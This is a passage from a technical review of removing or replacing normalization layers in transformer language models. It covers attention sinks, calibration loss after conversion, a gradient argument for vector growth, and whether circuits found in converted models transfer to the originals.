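Ryabykin, Zhelavskaya and colleagues (2026), in *DaMN*, worked mainly on image models but also tried GPT-2 and the newer Qwen2.5. Instead of one constant per normalization, they fit a separate multiplier and offset for each coordinate:

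1. Run sample data through the model and record the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate before and after the first normalization.
2. Replace the normalization with the multiplier and offset that turn the recorded input statistics into the output statistics.
3. Run the data through the changed model to measure the next normalization, and continue in this way to the last one.

The replacement has the same form as batch normalization with fixed statistics. After fitting it, Ryabykin and colleagues fine-tune the model.

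Their tests on image-sharpening networks support replacing normalizations one at a time. When they measured every normalization on the original MambaIR network and replaced them all at once, the network produced invalid numbers, and fine-tuning couldn't fix this. When they measured each normalization after replacing the earlier ones, fine-tuning brought the score to 29.14, close to the original's 29.19. Both approaches worked on a second network, SRFormer, with only a small difference after fine-tuning.

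Numerical precision was an additional problem in language models. Ryabykin and colleagues at first computed each variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, using 16-bit numbers. If a coordinate has a mean of 100 and a variance of 1, these are 10,001 and 10,000. The 16-bit format rounds both to 9,984, so the computed variance is zero and the multiplier becomes infinite. Such errors made activations explode.

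For GPT-2, switching to an algorithm that avoids subtracting two large numbers made it safe to delete about 70% of the normalizations. For Qwen2.5, keeping the simple formula but storing the sums as 64-bit numbers greatly reduced the numerical problems. Deleting 70% of the normalizations saves computing time, but it helps circuit analysis much less, because each remaining normalization still rescales the output of every earlier component.

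## What models without normalization show about the originals

The converted GPT-2 models predict text almost as well as the originals, but some of their internals differ. These differences are relevant to why attention heads favour the first token, and to whether researchers lose much by treating the normalization scale as a constant.

### First tokens lose their length but keep most of the attention

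In GPT-2 Medium without normalization, the first token's vector has a length of about 300 to 500 at every layer, while in the original it reaches 3,600. Baroni and colleagues saw the same change in runs without the penalty on unequal scales, so the penalty can't be the only cause. With a constant scale, a very long vector would produce oversized keys and values, so training already favors a shorter one.

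Attention to the first token changed much less. Baroni and colleagues found that the share of heads giving the first token at least 30% of their attention fell from 55.3% in the original (95% confidence interval 53.1% to 58.1%) to 45.3% in the converted model (42.0% to 48.5%), a difference of about 38 of the model's 384 heads. The measure is coarse, since a head that drops from 35% to 25% counts the same as one that drops from 90% to zero. The comparison also uses the original model rather than the fine-tuned control, so fine-tuning alone may explain part of the fall.

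Most of these heads evidently don't need a long first-token vector. Baroni and colleagues suggest that the models have other ways to favour the first position. An obvious one in GPT-2 is the learned position embedding added to each token, which is the same for the first position in every text. A head's key matrix can respond to the direction of that embedding whatever the length of the token's vector.

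*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026), by contrast, calls the length of the first token's vector a "critical precursor" of the attention sink. In Llama 2, the vector becomes long around layer 2, the same layer where heads start to attend to that token. Matching timing is weak evidence of cause, but it agrees with the Llama 3 8B experiment described earlier, where keeping the vector short removed every sink. The most likely explanation for the conflict is that the Llama experiment changed a finished model, whereas GPT-2 Medium had 500 steps of training to adapt. A trained model can depend on the long vector even though it could easily learn a substitute with more training.

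Models trained from scratch also show that vector length and attention can change independently. When Sun and colleagues switched off weight decay in their 7-billion-parameter model, the largest activation rose from 3,818 to 12,275 while the sink ratio fell from 46.0% to 33.8%. Training on twice as much text had the opposite effect, lowering the largest activation to 1,848 and raising the sink ratio to 63.3%. All these activations are large enough to dominate the normalized vector, so the results mainly show that extra length beyond that point adds little.

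Head size mattered more. Increasing the dimensions per head from 8 to 128 raised the sink ratio from 4.1% to 46.0%. Sun and colleagues explain that a larger head has more room to keep the first token's key apart from the others.

Post-norm models are less informative here. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) also found attention sinks in a post-norm model, at a rate of 13.54% by the paper's own measure. The model still produced massive activations, but they appeared just before each normalization and not in the vectors passed to the next block.

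### Overconfident predictions

Removing normalization made the models more confident than they should be. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy of the predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53, roughly equivalent to going from an even choice among 17 tokens to one among 13.

The converted model has lower entropy than the original, but its predictions are no more accurate. When a model's probabilities are right, its average entropy equals its average loss. The converted model's loss is above its average entropy of 2.53 on all three test sets in the previous section, so it is overconfident. The original's loss is below its average entropy of 2.86 on all three, so it is, if anything, slightly underconfident.

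Baroni and colleagues also measured calibration error, the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. It rose to 0.034 in the converted model. Their paper lists the original's error as 0.0019, but with a confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020, so the correct figure is probably 0.019. If so, the error almost doubled, rather than growing eighteenfold.

The loss of entropy neurons explains only part of the drop in entropy. Averaging out the three strongest ones in the original model lowered its entropy by a little over 3%, whereas removing normalization lowered it by about 12%. Weaker entropy neurons may account for some of the rest. Baroni and colleagues suspect that attention heads and MLPs also estimate uncertainty less accurately when the size of their input varies. The slides for *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* list the cause as an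 open question.

### Why cross-entropy can reward longer vectors

Kanavalau and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why confidence can drift once the final normalization is gone. Let h be a token's final vector and L the loss on the next token. With a final normalization, the length of h has no effect on the logits, so the gradient has no component along h:

h · ∇L = 0

Layer normalization rescales the final residual vector to a fixed length, so making the vector longer or shorter beforehand doesn't directly reduce the training loss. (This is exact only if the small constant ε is zero.) To change its confidence at one token, a normalized model has to change the vector's direction. Entropy neurons do this by adding to the part of the vector that the unembedding ignores.

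Without the final normalization, the logits z grow in proportion to h. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a token's logit is that token's probability p, minus 1 for the correct token y. Multiplying each derivative by its logit and adding up gives

h · ∇L = (p₁z₁ + p₂z₂ + …) − z_y

This is the average logit, weighted by the model's probabilities, minus the correct token's logit. Suppose the correct token leads every other by at least m. The other tokens share a probability of 1 − p_y, and each of their logits is at least m below z_y, so

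h · ∇L ≤ −(1 − p_y) m

h · ∇L is negative, so a small step of gradient descent makes h longer. For example, if two tokens have logits of 2 and 0 and the first is correct, h · ∇L is −0.24. Making h 10% longer raises the correct token's logit to 2.2 and lowers the loss from 0.127 to 0.105, although the model has learned nothing new about the text. Kanavalau and colleagues call this "logit chasing".

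This argument explains why the scale can move, but not why a model would end up overconfident on new text. The model gives the first token a probability of 88%. When the second token is correct, h · ∇L is +1.76, and the push to shorten the vector is much stronger than the push to lengthen it when the first token is correct. If the first token is correct 88% of the time, the two pushes cancel on average. Lengthening the vector therefore lowers the average cross-entropy only while the model is less confident than its accuracy on the training text justifies.

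Overconfidence on new text must have a further cause, such as a difference between the training text and the test text, or vectors that are too long at particular tokens. Dividing all of the converted model's logits by one suitable constant could separate these explanations. If this restored the model's calibration, the overall scale would be the problem; otherwise, the errors would differ from token to token.

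### Anchoring the scale with a fixed target

Kanavalau and colleagues' fixed-target penalty, mentioned in the previous section, is λ(r − s)², where r is the root mean square of h and s is the target. Its gradient is

2λ(r − s)/(d r) × h

It points along h, so it shortens a vector that is too long and lengthens one that is too short. Its product with h is 2λr(r − s). With λ = 0.1 and a target of 10, this balances the push of 0.24 from the example when r is about 10.12, so the vector ends up only about 1% longer than the target.

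In the models trained on children's stories, the penalty suppressed the growth in logits and brought gradient sizes throughout the network close to those in models that kept their final normalization. These measurements don't establish whether a fixed target also restores calibration. As in ordinary models with a final normalization, training could still raise confidence by enlarging the unembedding, which the penalty doesn't constrain.

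### From "can be removed" to "does little"

Heimersheim argued that the success of removing layer normalization supports the common practice of treating its scale as a constant. If GPT-2 Small can do nearly as well without the division, then the division probably matters little, and linearizing it "probably does not obscure important model behaviour." Heimersheim acknowledged in a footnote that the model "absolutely does not work" with constant scales before fine-tuning, but considered it a good sign that the model adjusts relatively easily.

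Fine-tuning used a small part of the original training data, and such a quick recovery would be unlikely if the original model had relied on layer normalization's division for much of its knowledge. But the original weights may still have used the division, since the experiment shows only that some nearby set of weights works without it. Fine-tuning could have moved a computation into other weights. This seems to have happened in the first-token results, where most sink heads kept their behaviour after the long vectors disappeared.

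Removing normalization sometimes made the loss jump, which shows that fine-tuning had damage to repair. Finding which weight changes repaired it would be good evidence about what normalization had been doing, but no published study appears to have traced this.

Average loss also detects some functions poorly. Removing layer normalization raised GPT-2 Medium's loss by only 0.025 relative to its control, yet the model lost a working mechanism for regulating confidence, and its entropy fell by 12% relative to the original. A function that matters only on rare inputs would be even harder to detect this way, as the three disastrous sequences for GPT-2 XL illustrate. The small gap in loss that remained after longer fine-tuning also suggests that the division is useful.

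Results from GPT-2 are hard to extrapolate to current models. Within the GPT-2 family, Baroni and colleagues found that ablating entropy neurons has much less effect in the larger models, possibly because those models' null space is less clearly defined. That trend alone suggests that normalization matters less as models grow, but LLaMA2 7B, which is larger than any GPT-2 model, has entropy neurons that work mostly through the scale. Many newer models also have far more extreme first-token vectors than GPT-2, and Heimersheim warned that removing normalization might be impossible in larger models.

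Finally, successfully removing normalization provides little evidence about how accurate a frozen scale is in the original model. Baroni and colleagues measured errors in GPT-2 Small about half the size of the average head's effect, and training a second model without these errors does not reduce them in the original.

### Whether circuits carry over to the original

An analyst who finds a circuit in a converted model has an exact account of the direct paths in that model, but the original may not contain the same circuit. Heimersheim didn't know whether circuits would carry over, but was encouraged by evidence that other interpretability tools, such as sparse autoencoders, can transfer between related models. Baroni and colleagues say the converted models can stand in for the originals because their internals are similar, but advise caution because the match isn't exact.

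There is some evidence that the converted models work like the originals, but it is coarse. In each GPT-2 model, the same neurons have the weights characteristic of entropy neurons in the original, control and converted versions. In the task with two names, patching the residual stream gave very similar patterns across layers and positions in all three versions of GPT-2 Small, so information about the names probably follows much the same route. However, patching the whole stream can't show whether the same heads move that information or whether they combine it in the same way.

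The entropy neurons have weights that look the same in both models, but they have no effect in the converted one, so comparing weights can mislead. Circuits that involve confidence or the first token are therefore the least safe to transfer.

Few studies have used the converted models so far. Heimersheim mentioned two unfinished projects in 2024, by Giglemiani and Janiak, and Kanavalau and colleagues used the later models only to compare losses. No published study appears to have found a detailed circuit in a converted model and then tested it in the original. Such a test would involve ablating the circuit's components in both models and in the control that was fine-tuned with normalization in place, because fine-tuning alone can change a circuit.

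Findings from a model without normalization need to transfer to the original if the goal is to explain a model that people use, but not if the goal is to understand any one capable language model in full, as Heimersheim's was.

### Models that never had normalization

A model trained without normalization avoids the question of faithfulness, because there is no original for it to match. The designs differ in what a component receives from the residual stream x once an analyst has folded the gain and bias:

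| Model | Coordinate i of the input | Effect of the other coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RMSNorm model | xᵢ/RMS(x) | all of them change the divisor |
| Converted GPT-2 | a constant times xᵢ, after centring | none once centring is folded |
| TinyModel | xᵢ | none |
| DynamicTanh | tanh(αxᵢ) | none |
| Derf | erf(αxᵢ + s) | none |

TinyModel, which Noa Nabeshima released in 2024, is a four-layer language model trained on simple children's stories. It comes with sparse autoencoders and transcoders. Because it has no normalization divisor, the connection between two features along the residual stream is the same number for every text. Analysts still have to explain the attention patterns and work out when each feature becomes active. The model's simplicity makes it useful for testing methods, but its narrow task and small size make it a poor guide to what normalization does in larger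 models.

DynamicTanh works at a much larger scale. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, trained LLaMA models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, once with RMSNorm and once with DynamicTanh. The final losses differed by at most 0.01, and the average scores on 15 tasks were the same. The DynamicTanh versions needed an extra learned multiplier after the embedding and a carefully chosen starting value for α, a single learned number in each layer.

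The idea for DynamicTanh came from plotting LayerNorm's inputs against its outputs in trained image and speech models. The points from any one token lie on a straight line, because normalization divides all its coordinates by the same number. Tokens with extreme values have flatter lines, so the points from many tokens together form an S-shaped curve. About 99% of the points fall in its nearly straight middle section. In two image models, DynamicTanh's learned α ended up roughly proportional to 1 divided by the typical standard deviation of the layer's input. DynamicTanh therefore roughly multiplies its input by a constant and limits extreme values.

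That limit seems necessary for training. When Zhu and colleagues replaced tanh with the identity function, two image models failed to train. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same failure with a plain linear function, but clipping the function's output to between −1 and 1 brought accuracy to 82.3%, equal to LayerNorm's. A trained GPT-2 can run without either the division or the limit, so stable training appears to require more than inference does.

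Chen and colleagues tried many S-shaped functions and chose Derf, which is based on the error function from statistics and has a learned shift s. Derf beat LayerNorm on images, speech and DNA. In a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model, it only matched LayerNorm. Both had a loss of 2.94, compared with 2.97 for DynamicTanh. This result and DynamicTanh's much worse one in Qiu and colleagues' experiments suggest that replacements for normalization are less reliable in language models than the LLaMA results alone would imply.

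### What coordinate-wise functions leave to explain

Dropping the shared scale removes one kind of interference. If an analyst removes a write of (0, 2) from a stream of (1, 3), RMSNorm raises the first coordinate of the next component's input from 0.45 to 1, even though the write didn't change that coordinate. With DynamicTanh at α = 0.5, the coordinate is 0.46 both before and after the removal. Without the shared scale, an entropy neuron also couldn't shrink all the logits by lengthening the stream. And because tanh never exceeds 1, a single odd token can't produce the enormous logits seen in the converted GPT-2 XL.

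However, the path algebra gets harder. Where RMSNorm has a single divisor for each token, DynamicTanh multiplies each coordinate by its own number, tanh(αxᵢ)/xᵢ. In the two-head model from the start, the path through both heads becomes

W_U D_f W₂ D₂ W₁ D₁ x

where each D is a diagonal matrix that depends on the token. Unlike a single divisor, these matrices can't move to the front, so the weights alone no longer give the path's effect even up to an overall factor. An analyst can still record them on one run and hold them fixed, but has to store one number per coordinate instead of one per token. Derf also adds a constant term, because its shift makes the output nonzero when the input is zero.

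DynamicTanh also changes the stream's direction. Doubling the stream (1, 3) leaves RMSNorm's output unchanged, but changes DynamicTanh's from (0.46, 0.91) to (0.76, 1.00), bringing the two coordinates closer together. Features usually spread over many coordinates, and two features that share a coordinate can still interfere when that coordinate nears tanh's limit. The analyst also can no longer freely rotate the stream, because tanh acts on each coordinate separately. Baroni and colleagues therefore object that DynamicTanh leaves a nonlinear function whose role nobody understands.

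How much this matters depends on how often coordinates leave the nearly linear range. Tanh differs from a straight line by 0.3% at αxᵢ = 0.1 and by 24% at αxᵢ = 1. The 99% figure describes LayerNorm in image and speech models, so it may not hold for a language model trained with DynamicTanh.

The clipped linear function might suit circuit analysis better than tanh or Derf. It is exactly linear until a coordinate reaches the limit, so an analyst could record which coordinates it clips and treat the rest as multiplied by a constant. Chen and colleagues tested it only on images.
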